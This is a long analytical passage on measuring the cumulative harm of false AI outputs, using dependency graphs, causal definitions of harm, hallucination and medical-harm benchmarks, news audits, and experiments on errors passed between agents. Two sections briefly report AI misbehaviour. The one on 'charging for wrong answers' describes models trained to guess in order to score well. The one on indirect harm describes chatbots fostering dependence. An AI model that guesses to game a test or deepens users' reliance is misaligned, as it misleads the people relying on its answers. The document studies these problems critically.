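Relying on a false claim doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. A dependency graph can allow for this if each arrow has a weight, the probability that an error in the first claim makes the second one wrong. Suppose claim A supports B with a weight of 0.5 and C with a weight of 0.2, and B supports D with a weight of 0.5. If A is wrong, the expected number of errors is:

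1 (A itself) + 0.5 (B) + 0.2 (C) + 0.5 × 0.5 (D) = 1.95

An error in C alone counts as 1, because nothing rests on it. An error rate would treat A and C as equals.

The same graph can include costs. If A, B and C each cost 10 dollars a day when wrong and D costs 100, an error in A has an expected cost of 10 + 5 + 2 + 25 = 42 dollars a day. More than half of that comes from D, even though D is two steps from A and will probably be right.

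For larger graphs, one multiplies the weights along every path from A and adds up the results. This works as long as no two paths lead to the same claim. Suppose C also supports D, with a weight of 0.5. The path through B gives D a 0.25 chance of being wrong and the path through C gives it a 0.10 chance, which add up to 0.35. But sometimes both paths fail at once, and D can only be wrong once. If the two paths fail independently, the right figure is:

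1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.10) = 0.325

The difference is small here because the weights are small. If all four arrows had a weight of 0.9, adding the paths would give D a 162 per cent chance of being wrong, when the right figure is about 96 per cent.

Paths that share an arrow are not independent, so the correction above doesn't work for them either. In a big graph, simulating the error is easier. A computer randomly selects which arrows pass the error on, counts the wrong claims, and repeats this thousands of times.

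The graph also has to show how the supports combine. The calculation above assumes that either B or C can mislead the person who writes D. If that person compares the two and accepts them only when they agree, D goes wrong only when both are wrong in the same way. The probability of that is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the second source reduces the risk instead of adding to it. Nobody can determine these weights from the documents alone, but experiments that pass errors between agents can provide some of them.

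### The standing share of false claims

So far the correction rate m has been a single number. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) offers one way to break it down. A discursive network is a group of people and language models that exchange statements. In the simplest model, each member holds either a true or a false version of a claim. At each step, a true claim may drift into a false one (with probability p), or a member may fabricate a falsehood in its place (λ). A member who holds a false claim may repair it unaided (q), or another network may detect it (d).

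Without outside detection, if a share f of the claims is false, then (p + λ)(1 − f) of all claims turn false at each step and q × f turn true. The share stops changing when the two are equal:

f = (p + λ) / (p + λ + q)

Gutiérrez uses p = 0.02, λ = 0.055 and q = 0.05, which give a standing share of 0.60. At each step, the network's share moves an eighth of the remaining distance toward 0.60, wherever it starts. He chose these values to match the high error rates in some published tests and did not fit them to a real network.

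He then links the network to a second one that detects 19 per cent of its false claims at each step. One of his formulas, λ/d, gives a new share of 0.29, which matches his simulations. A more general formula covers n linked networks by replacing q with q + (n − 1)d, and it gives 0.24 for the same pair. The results differ because the first calculation removes a detected falsehood, while the second turns it into a true claim. The first formula also holds only when λ/d equals p/(p + q), so nobody can use it to calculate the effect of better detection alone.

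The general formula seems the better guide. It implies that nine networks checking one another would bring the false share below 5 per cent, but Gutiérrez assumes that each network detects errors independently of the others. Language models that were trained on much the same text may well miss the same errors, in which case nine would be too few.

The most useful part of the model for cumulative harm is the correction rate q + (n − 1)d, which can replace m. If each step lasts a day, a network on its own has a correction rate of 0.05, and its falsehoods last 20 days on average. Adding one partner raises the rate to 0.24 and cuts the average to about four days. If an error's dependents grow at a rate of 0.05 a day and the shop's other figures stay the same, the partner reduces the expected total from unlimited to about 105 dollars.

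The standing share can hide such differences. If p, λ and q were all ten times lower, 60 per cent of the claims would still be false, but each falsehood would last 200 steps on average instead of 20. The total would be the same if every false claim had the same fixed number of dependents, since 60 per cent of the claims would still be causing harm at any moment. But if dependents accumulate with age, the slower network is much worse. The model also leaves out severity.

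### Compared with what?

The cost c should leave out losses that would have happened anyway, and people who study harm formally disagree about how to do this. Richens and colleagues compare each person's outcome with that of their default action:

harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is utility, a number for how well off the person is. The "max" means that someone who ended up better off counts as zero, so their gain doesn't cancel out another person's loss.

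Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use a default level of utility instead, roughly what the person could reasonably expect. If an action caused the outcome, its harm is:

harm = max(0, min(default, U(alternative)) − U(actual))

The alternative is whichever other action gives the largest figure. In one of the paper's examples, a waiter can expect a tip of 20 dollars, but Alice has only 5 dollars in cash and leaves him 1. She has harmed him by 4 dollars, not 19, because 5 was the most she could give. Similarly, if nobody yet knows the right dose of a new drug, the best a model could do is admit that it doesn't know. The harm of a wrong answer is then measured against that admission, not against a perfect answer.

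The two definitions give different figures for the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example, both of which leave 80 per cent of patients alive. Compared with no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody. The second kills 20 per cent of patients but harms only the half of them who would have recovered without it.

Beckers and colleagues calculate that the first treatment harms 16 per cent of patients and the second harms 20 per cent. The 20 per cent includes everyone whom the second treatment kills, even patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Under the first treatment, 20 per cent die of the disease, and the second would have saved 80 per cent of those, so the share harmed is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If a hospital gave 1,000 patients the first treatment, the total number harmed would be either zero or 160, depending on the method used.

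Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to give no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that where guidelines require a treatment, that treatment is the default, so a doctor who withholds it does harm. They also object that their critics compare every patient's outcome with that patient's best option, whereas medicine usually describes a drug's harms by comparison with a placebo. Neither side gives a general rule for choosing the default, and both consider this flexibility an advantage.

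The comparison used for a false output should probably depend on the decision being made. A developer considering a repair needs to compare the false answer with what the model would answer after the repair. A hospital deciding whether to keep the model needs to compare the model with how its nurses found doses before. The two resulting figures can both be correct, but they measure different things and shouldn't be added together.

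The baseline also has to stay fixed. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) gives an example from image classifiers that let a person correct the concepts behind a prediction. A change in training lowered the worst measured harm from partial corrections by 0.0042, but only because the predictions before any correction worsened by 0.0111 while the corrected ones worsened by 0.0069. Similarly, if a hospital's nurses got out of practice because they relied on the model, each year's comparison with unaided nurses would make the model look less harmful, even if its answers stayed the same.

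### Two wrong answers and one overdose

Suppose a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient, and she would have found the same wrong dose in an old handbook if she hadn't asked. The patient would have received the overdose either way, so simply comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened implies that the chatbot did no harm, which few people would accept. Philosophers call such cases preemption, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of Batman dying of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him.

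The paper deals with preemption by holding some of the facts fixed. The handbook stayed shut in reality, so it also stays shut in the imagined case without the chatbot's answer. No overdose occurs in that case, so the answer is a cause of the harm. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by ignoring the path of influence from the chatbot's answer to the nurse's use of the handbook.

Each side thinks the other's method is too loose. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that analysts who can choose which paths to ignore can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues respond with a story about an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If one holds fixed that the first sniper never fired,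 a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed him, even though he would have died whatever the officer did.

A cumulative total is harder to compute when a nurse asks two chatbots and gets the same wrong dose from both, and either answer alone would have convinced her. If one answer is removed, the overdose still happens, so adding up the separate comparisons gives zero harm. Attributing the whole overdose to each chatbot counts the harm twice. Holding the other answer fixed doesn't help, because that answer is enough to cause the overdose. Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the two answers are a cause only together.

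This suggests removing all the false outputs in a set at once and comparing the result with what happened. A 1,000-dollar injury then counts as 1,000 dollars. Anyone who needs to know how much each developer should pay can divide the sum afterwards, perhaps equally.

A chain of errors can also lead to double counting. If a second model summarizes the patient's record and repeats the wrong dose, the summary is a dependent of the first answer and also a false output. Adding H for both counts the overdose twice. *AvalancheBench* already labels errors as roots or as inherited, and a measure could use those labels to count each consequence once, under the root. The summary would count separately only for harm that the first answer would not have caused, such as harm at another hospital that received the summary but never saw the record.

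### Distant harms and small harms

Economists usually discount future losses, which means counting a loss as smaller the later it comes. With a discount rate of r per day, the expected total becomes:

c × D0 / (m + r − g)

At 3 per cent a year, r is about 0.00008 a day, so discounting takes only 16 dollars off the 2,000-dollar total in the table. Discounting matters far more for errors that last for years. Suppose an error in an archive has two dependents that each cost 10 dollars a day, and its correction rate is 2 per cent a year. Without growth, the expected total is 365,000 dollars before discounting and 146,000 after.

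Discounting also makes some infinite totals finite, even if no errors are corrected sooner. Companies routinely discount money, but it is much less obvious that a kidney injury in ten years matters less than one today. Reporting injuries separately and discounting only the money would be clearer.

Adding up the harm to different people also lets many tiny harms equal or outweigh a death. If a wrong film date costs someone one cent and a death counts as 10 million dollars, a billion wrong film dates count as much as one fatal dose. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar example from the philosopher Norcross. Most people think that one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches, but if a headache does any harm, enough of them will outweigh the death in a plain sum.

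The measure should also account for fairness. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of the same poor minority. The total harm is equal, so they suggest adding a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the general average by more than a set margin. A persistent error about a drug that only a few patients take might incur this penalty.

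They also suggest weighting probabilities the way people perceive them. Drivers, for example, tend to treat a one in two million chance of a fatal crash as zero. Such weighting may explain what people choose, but it would be a strange way to count losses, since people also die from risks they ignore. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and road deaths rose. A plain sum seems better for a cumulative measure, if whoever publishes it also shows how much of the total comes from serious harms and who suffered them.

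### The cost of tracing causes

All these calculations require somebody to find out what a false output led to. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason not to base rules for AI systems on damage. To enforce a rule against damaging falsehoods, an inspector would have to verify that damage had occurred by tracing events well beyond the statement itself, which is difficult and expensive. The inspector could also miss people who suffered only indirectly or never realized they had been deceived.

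The paper instead proposes a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. An inspector can apply this rule by looking at the statement and the available evidence, without knowing who read the statement. The paper allows that later standards might also consider whether a falsehood caused harm.

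A measure of total harm doesn't need a verdict on each statement, so it avoids this objection, which is a strong one against using damage to test individual statements. A hospital could choose at random which wards use the model, then compare injuries in the wards with and without it. The difference estimates the model's average effect, and no one has to trace individual doses to calculate it.

However, such a comparison gives only the net effect. Both treatments for the imaginary disease have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so a trial could not show that one of them kills patients who would have recovered. If 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with treatment, those who die because of the treatment could make up anywhere from zero to 20 per cent of all treated patients. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions about how the treatment works.

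*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that gives a human expert a set of possible answers to choose from. It counts harm only where the expert would have been right without the software. Under certain assumptions, a developer can use ordinary observations to estimate the average harm, or at least put bounds on it, and then look for settings that keep it below a chosen limit. This situation is much simpler than a hospital where several documents repeat one wrong dose, but it shows that estimating gross harm doesn't always require investigating each case.

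Recording dependents as they arise would also take less work than reconstructing them later. The project map that Celik and Al-Hashimi propose would do this for research, and a hospital's software could record which prescriptions draw on an AI-generated entry. This would still take work, because staff would have to keep such records for true outputs as well as false ones. A hospital could trace a random sample of errors in full and estimate the rest, although a modest sample would probably miss the few most harmful errors.

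Indirect harm remains the hardest part of the objection. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing language models around users' well-being, points out that single-session tests miss harms that build up slowly, such as hardening beliefs and growing over-reliance. Families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of increasing dependence and withdrawal, and rarely a single disastrous reply. A dependency graph cannot easily represent this kind of harm, because no one document or decision depends on any one false statement. A total that includes only traced dependents would therefore be too low.

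## Benchmarks of how often outputs are false and how serious the errors are

Most of the available figures on false outputs come from benchmarks. General-knowledge benchmarks count errors without weighting them by severity. Some medical benchmarks also grade errors by the harm they could do to a patient.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether models answer factual questions correctly and decline to answer when they can't. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer,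 such as a name, a date or a number.

The model answers from memory, without web search or other tools, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

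If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four categories, in that order, the main scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 30 / 50, or 60 per cent, but only 30 per cent of its responses are false. Among the 80 questions it attempted, the share is 37.5 per cent.

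A better model might get 80 questions right, get 12 wrong and decline 8. Its hallucination rate is also 60 per cent, although it gives fewer than half as many false answers. Estimating harm requires the share of all responses that are false, because multiplying that share by the number of questions people ask gives the number of false outputs.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists the last results for the original questions, in which MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 per cent.

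### Results for the models of 2026

Net scores rose quickly. In the original paper, the highest was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis later ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and GPT-6 Astra eventually reached 44. The company then replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

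At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by Carbon with 11 per cent.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable got 68 per cent right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22 per cent wrong, or about 660 of the 3,000. That is a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Fable gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many false ones.

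The 22 and 5 per cent figures are not estimates of how often these models are wrong in daily use, because the questions are deliberately difficult and many people use models that can search the web. The test also gives every question the same weight.

Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that their overall scores hardly changed. But a model could miss different questions each time and still get the same score, so stable scores don't distinguish persistent errors from occasional ones.

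### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that other tests have encouraged models to guess. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess on such a test can earn a point but can't lose one, so training a model to score well tends to produce a model that guesses. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

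Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is more than zero, the score for declining. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns that condition into:

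p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) > 0

The two pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above the target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper's September 2025 version prints 2, apparently by mistake), and 9 points at t = 0.9.

AA-Omniscience's net score takes off one point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 0.5, although the instructions ask only for confidence and give no number. The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. The table applies four penalties to the approximate shares of right and wrong answers calculated above:

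| Confidence target | Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable is ahead when mistakes carry no penalty but falls behind once the penalty exceeds about half a point. The bottom two rows probably exaggerate the gap, since a model might decline more questions if told that a mistake would lose it nine points. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by testing a model at several targets and comparing its accuracy and error rates.

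In principle, anyone who could estimate the cumulative cost of an error could use that estimate to set the penalty. If a right answer is worth B dollars to the user and a wrong one costs L dollars, the matching penalty is L/B points and the matching confidence target is L/(B + L). Suppose a shop gains 20 dollars from a correct figure for a courier's charge and loses 200 from a wrong one. The model should answer only if it is at least 91 per cent sure. If employees keep copying the wrong figure into new price lists and the expected loss grows to 2,000 dollars, the target rises to 99 per cent.

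Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary target, or even a random one, provided the instructions state it. That is reasonable for a test meant to discourage guessing, but the test penalizes an error before anyone has used the answer. The model therefore loses as many points for a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects within an hour as for one that stays in a patient's record for a year.

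The scheme also has only three outcomes (correct, incorrect and "I don't know"), and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the size of an error. They say it would be natural to consider the number of errors in long answers such as biographies.

### The price of a correct answer

*Cost-of-Pass* measures how much a user must spend to get a correct answer. If each attempt costs C and is correct with probability R, a user needs 1/R attempts on average, so the expected cost is C/R. The paper compares this with the cost of hiring a human expert and takes the cheapest option. By that measure, the price of a correct solution to a hard mathematical problem roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

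If one model costs 2 cents per attempt and is right 40 per cent of the time, and another costs 10 cents and is right 80 per cent of the time, a correct answer costs on average 5 cents from the first and 12.5 cents from the second. The first model is the better buy even though most of its answers are false, because the only cost of a false answer is the 2 cents for another attempt.

This makes sense for a puzzle whose solution anyone can check at no cost. But suppose a reviewer misses one wrong answer in ten. Of every 100 attempts by the cheap model, the reviewer accepts 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 13 per cent of the accepted answers are false. For the expensive model, the reviewer accepts 80 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 2.4 per cent are false. If each accepted false answer causes a 10-dollar loss, an accepted answer costs about 1.35 dollars with the cheap model and 37 cents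 with the expensive one.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model gives the same wrong dose every time, asking again won't help.

### Grading errors by what they could do to a patient

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, the most detailed severity test. It uses 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which family doctors and other generalists at Stanford had asked specialists for advice. The researchers changed details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then approved ten variations of each case, with changes such as an extra item of medical history that shouldn't affect the advice, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

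For each case, the researchers collected plausible actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9, on a scale that combines a standard scale for whether a treatment is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out would be severely harmful, and a rating of 1 means that carrying it out would be. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 indicate mild harm, and 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

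In one case, a patient with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted the next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication.

The main results from 2026 cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every system did worse on variations of the cases, so some errors depend on details irrelevant to the right treatment.

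Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors in NOHARM. A strict count of false outputs would miss most of them, because an omission isn't a false statement, but a doctor who assumed the model's list was complete would still be misled. Hospitals would do well to record omissions separately, since searching a patient's record for false sentences would not find them.

In NOHARM, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, and all the models did better than this baseline. The comparison is informative for patients who can't see a doctor, but most patients in these cases had a doctor. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study, in which 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with AI assistance than with conventional resources. A system can therefore make serious errors in some cases and still improve care on average.

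Wu and colleagues combine errors into one score by weighting mild, moderate and severe ones in the ratio 1:8:24. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. The study does not show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one, so the weights are suitable for comparing models but not for adding up injuries or converting them into money.

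The 24.6 per cent figure also needs to be read with care. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched one another. But it often counts an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it, which raises the count. Requiring three physicians to agree on severity lowers the count. Wu and colleagues say that their rates describe the selected cases, not how often such events occur in real clinics.

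*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gives models a clinician's harmful suggestion for what to do next and tests whether they repeat it. Clinicians labelled 259 such suggestions as causing no harm, mild, moderate or severe harm, or death. The researchers excluded 13 that caused no harm and used the remaining 246 to test whether models were more likely to repeat suggestions at some levels of harm than at others. Total harm depends on how often models repeat a suggestion as well as how severe it is, so a moderately harmful suggestion that they usually accept could injure more people than a deadly one that they nearly always reject.

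*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces expensive physician raters with a jury of language models that scores medical answers on seven dimensions, including psychological harm, economic harm and harm to a patient's autonomy. NOHARM's physicians rated only medical harm. A jury of models can grade new models much faster than physicians can, but its scores still need checking against human judgement, especially since the model judges in SHARP disagreed most about false and unreliable statements.

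In Artificial Analysis's Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 test, AI agents complete 120 tasks across 24 areas of law, and judges compare the resulting documents with the source files. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule suits court filings, where one invented case can discredit the rest, but it gives a document with one material hallucination the same score as a document with ten.

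### Audits of news answers

Broadcasters have tested AI assistants on questions closer to those that ordinary users ask. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Its journalists reviewed the answers and found significant problems in 51 per cent. The assistants introduced factual errors in 19 per cent of the answers that cited BBC content, and 13 per cent of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

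The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published a larger audit in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 per cent, and major problems with accuracy in 20 per cent. These categories overlap.

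Only the 20 per cent figure is close to a rate of false outputs, and even that includes outdated information. An answer with a missing or misleading source can be entirely true. The journalists also judged seriousness by professional standards rather than by the effect on readers. Misquoting a minister is a serious error in a news report but does most readers no harm, while a wrong polling date could cause someone to miss the vote. The assistants have changed a good deal since 2025, so the percentages describe that year's products.

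### What happens after the answer

None of these tests tracks how people use the answers. NOHARM calculates its rate of potential harm as if a doctor carried out the model's advice as a complete plan. In the randomized part of the study, physicians often left out the model's good recommendations, and they may leave out some of the bad ones too. The tests also end once somebody grades the answer, so they can't measure how long an error would last or how many documents would repeat it. Tests that follow an agent through a whole research project do capture some of the later work that relies on an error, but only within that project.

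Even an exact error rate leaves the total harm uncertain. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day, and its operator knows that 5 per cent of the answers, or 500, are false. If users act on 2 per cent of the false answers, 10 do damage, and if users act on 20 per cent, 100 do. Each damaging error costs 10 dollars a day until it is corrected. One day's errors then cost 100 dollars if users act on 10 of them and correct them within a day, and 30,000 dollars if users act on 100 and take 30 days to correct them. Halving the error rate would halve both figures, but the operator still would not know which is closer to the actual cost.

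## Experiments on errors passed between steps and agents

In some experiments, a second model or a later step of the same task builds on an earlier answer. These experiments come closer than benchmarks to measuring dependence. Some find that errors shrink along the way, and others find that they spread. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers built the chain of steps or models and what they counted as an error.

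### Three agents revising one answer

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions in sequence. The first agent answered a question, and the second received both and wrote a new version of the answer. In the longer chains, a third agent received everything written up to that point. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire.

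The average error score fell between the first and last answers, and it fell more in the three-agent chains than in the two-agent chains. It went from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains (an amplification factor of 0.644) and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains (a factor of 0.837).

To compute the score, software splits each answer into separate claims and checks every claim in two ways. One check compares the claim with a list of verified facts about the topic and finds how similar it is to the closest one. If that similarity is s, the claim's reference score is:

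r = (1 − s + λψ) / (1 + λ)

Here ψ is the claim's resemblance to known patterns of fabrication, and λ sets how much that resemblance counts. For the other check, a language model estimates how likely the claim is to be false. The two scores, each averaged over all the claims in an answer, then go into a weighted sum:

error score = w × reference score + (1 − w) × judge's score

The weight w rises as the claims match the reference list more closely and more evenly. It is at least one half unless the match is extremely poor, so the comparison with the list nearly always counts at least as much as the judge.

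That is a weakness, because this kind of similarity largely reflects a sentence's topic. "The daily dose is 50 milligrams" closely resembles "The daily dose is 5 milligrams". Suppose the similarity is 0.95, the judge's score is 0.9, w is 0.7 and λ is zero. The wrong dose scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305, lower than the average for first answers. A true claim in unusual wording also scores above zero. The error score is therefore not the share of claims that are false.

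While the error score fell, factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 in the three-agent chains. Jamshidi and colleagues explain this by matching the claims in each answer with the closest claims in the next one:

| What happened to the claim | Agent 1 to agent 2 | Agent 2 to agent 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% | 35.2% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
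| False claim preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| False claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Correction was the most common outcome. But some of the improvement came from agents deleting claims, and some true statements became false in revision. The third answer contained fewer doubtful statements but also somewhat less information.

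The table covers only claims that were already in the previous answer. Agents corrected 32 per cent of them at the first handoff and 39 per cent at the second, yet the error score in the longer chains fell by only about a fifth each time. Later agents may have added false claims, or the score may have fallen less because true claims also contribute to it.

The choice of models probably explains part of the decline too. The published averages for each model and each position are exactly consistent with GPT-5.3 always writing first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If so, LLaMA's low score could reflect the model, its position, or both. In a separate test that varied the order, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 wrote last, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. That reduction of about a fifth is a fairer estimate of the benefit of seeing earlier answers, because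 the same model wrote in both positions. In another comparison, a model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a model that answered only once.

### Predicting a longer chain

Jamshidi and colleagues also describe the chain with a recursive formula, in which each agent's error score depends on the previous one:

h(i) = α × h(i − 1) + μ × P + noise

Here h(i) is the score of agent i, and α is the part carried over from the previous agent. P is the error that comes from the question itself, for example because it is vague, and μ is its weight. If α lies between −1 and 1, the average score settles at μP / (1 − α). With α = 0.5 and μP = 0.1, a chain that starts at 0.42 falls to 0.31, then 0.255, and levels off at 0.20, and adding more agents would not bring it any lower.

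The paper leaves estimating α and μ to future work. Its averages imply that the second agent in the three-agent chains scored about 0.352, so the score fell by 0.071 and then by 0.079. If α were constant, each fall would be α times the one before, which would make α about 1.12. The falls would then grow with each agent until the score dropped below zero, which is impossible. More likely, α depends on the model, in which case results from three agents can't predict how a seventh would perform.

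The paper's experimental plan includes chains of five and seven agents and chains with a deliberately inserted error, but the paper reports no results for any of them. Results from the chains with inserted errors would have been especially useful, because they would have shown directly how often a known falsehood survives.

### The translation game

In the children's game of telephone, a message gets distorted as players whisper it from one to the next. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game to language models. A model translates a short English text into another language and back, then repeats the process on the result, for 100 rounds. Each translation starts from the latest version only, so the model never sees the original again.

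One of the texts was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. After 100 rounds, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

The main experiment used 150 texts each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Another model split every version into claims and checked them against the original, which the researchers assumed to be true. The score is the share of claims that the original supports. It fell slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and fastest with Thai in most tests. When Llama translated news items, the score changed by an average of −0.004 per step with French and −0.018 with Thai. For Mistral,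 a weaker translator, the figures were −0.007 and −0.038. These averages are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't apply to each of the 100 rounds, because 100 losses of 0.038 would total 3.8 and the score starts at 1.

In chains that mixed several languages and models, only 5 to 8 per cent of the claims still matched the original by the tenth round, and only 4 per cent did by the hundredth. If the loss was steady over the first ten rounds, each round removed about a quarter of the remaining accuracy. Each round contained three to five translations, so the loss per translation was roughly 6 to 9 per cent, and probably more at the start. The chain with the most languages did worst per round partly because each of its rounds contained more translations.

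Mohamed and colleagues found that the decline slowed when they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy on the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything also helped. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so a current system might well preserve details such as the lorry for much longer.

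### False claims inside a research run

A deep research agent plans searches, reads what it finds, writes interim summaries and repeats these steps until it can produce a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited this whole process in six agents, using a benchmark called DeepHalluBench. To make the benchmark hard, they ran a pool of existing questions through two other agents and kept the 75 that produced the most errors, then added 25 questions they had altered so that no answer existed.

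Software splits each run into claims and planned actions. It checks the claims against the documents the agent retrieved, then looks for actions that are plausible in themselves but depend on an earlier false claim. For example, an agent might wrongly note that a blogger lives in Lyon and then plan a search for bloggers' events there.

These actions were rare, making up 0.21 per cent of planned actions for Perplexity, 0.58 for OpenAI, 0.92 for Salesforce, 1.14 for Gemini and 1.76 for Qwen. Grok has no figure because its website does not show its plans. By comparison, 10 to 15 per cent of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved.

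This rate can understate how often false claims matter. Its denominator is all planned actions, including those that came before any false claim or had nothing to do with one. The rate also covers only actions, so it leaves out a false sentence in the final report that repeats a false interim summary. Finally, the checker can detect that an action depends on a false claim only if it first identifies the claim as false. On two standard sets of claims, it was right 95 and 87 per cent of the time.

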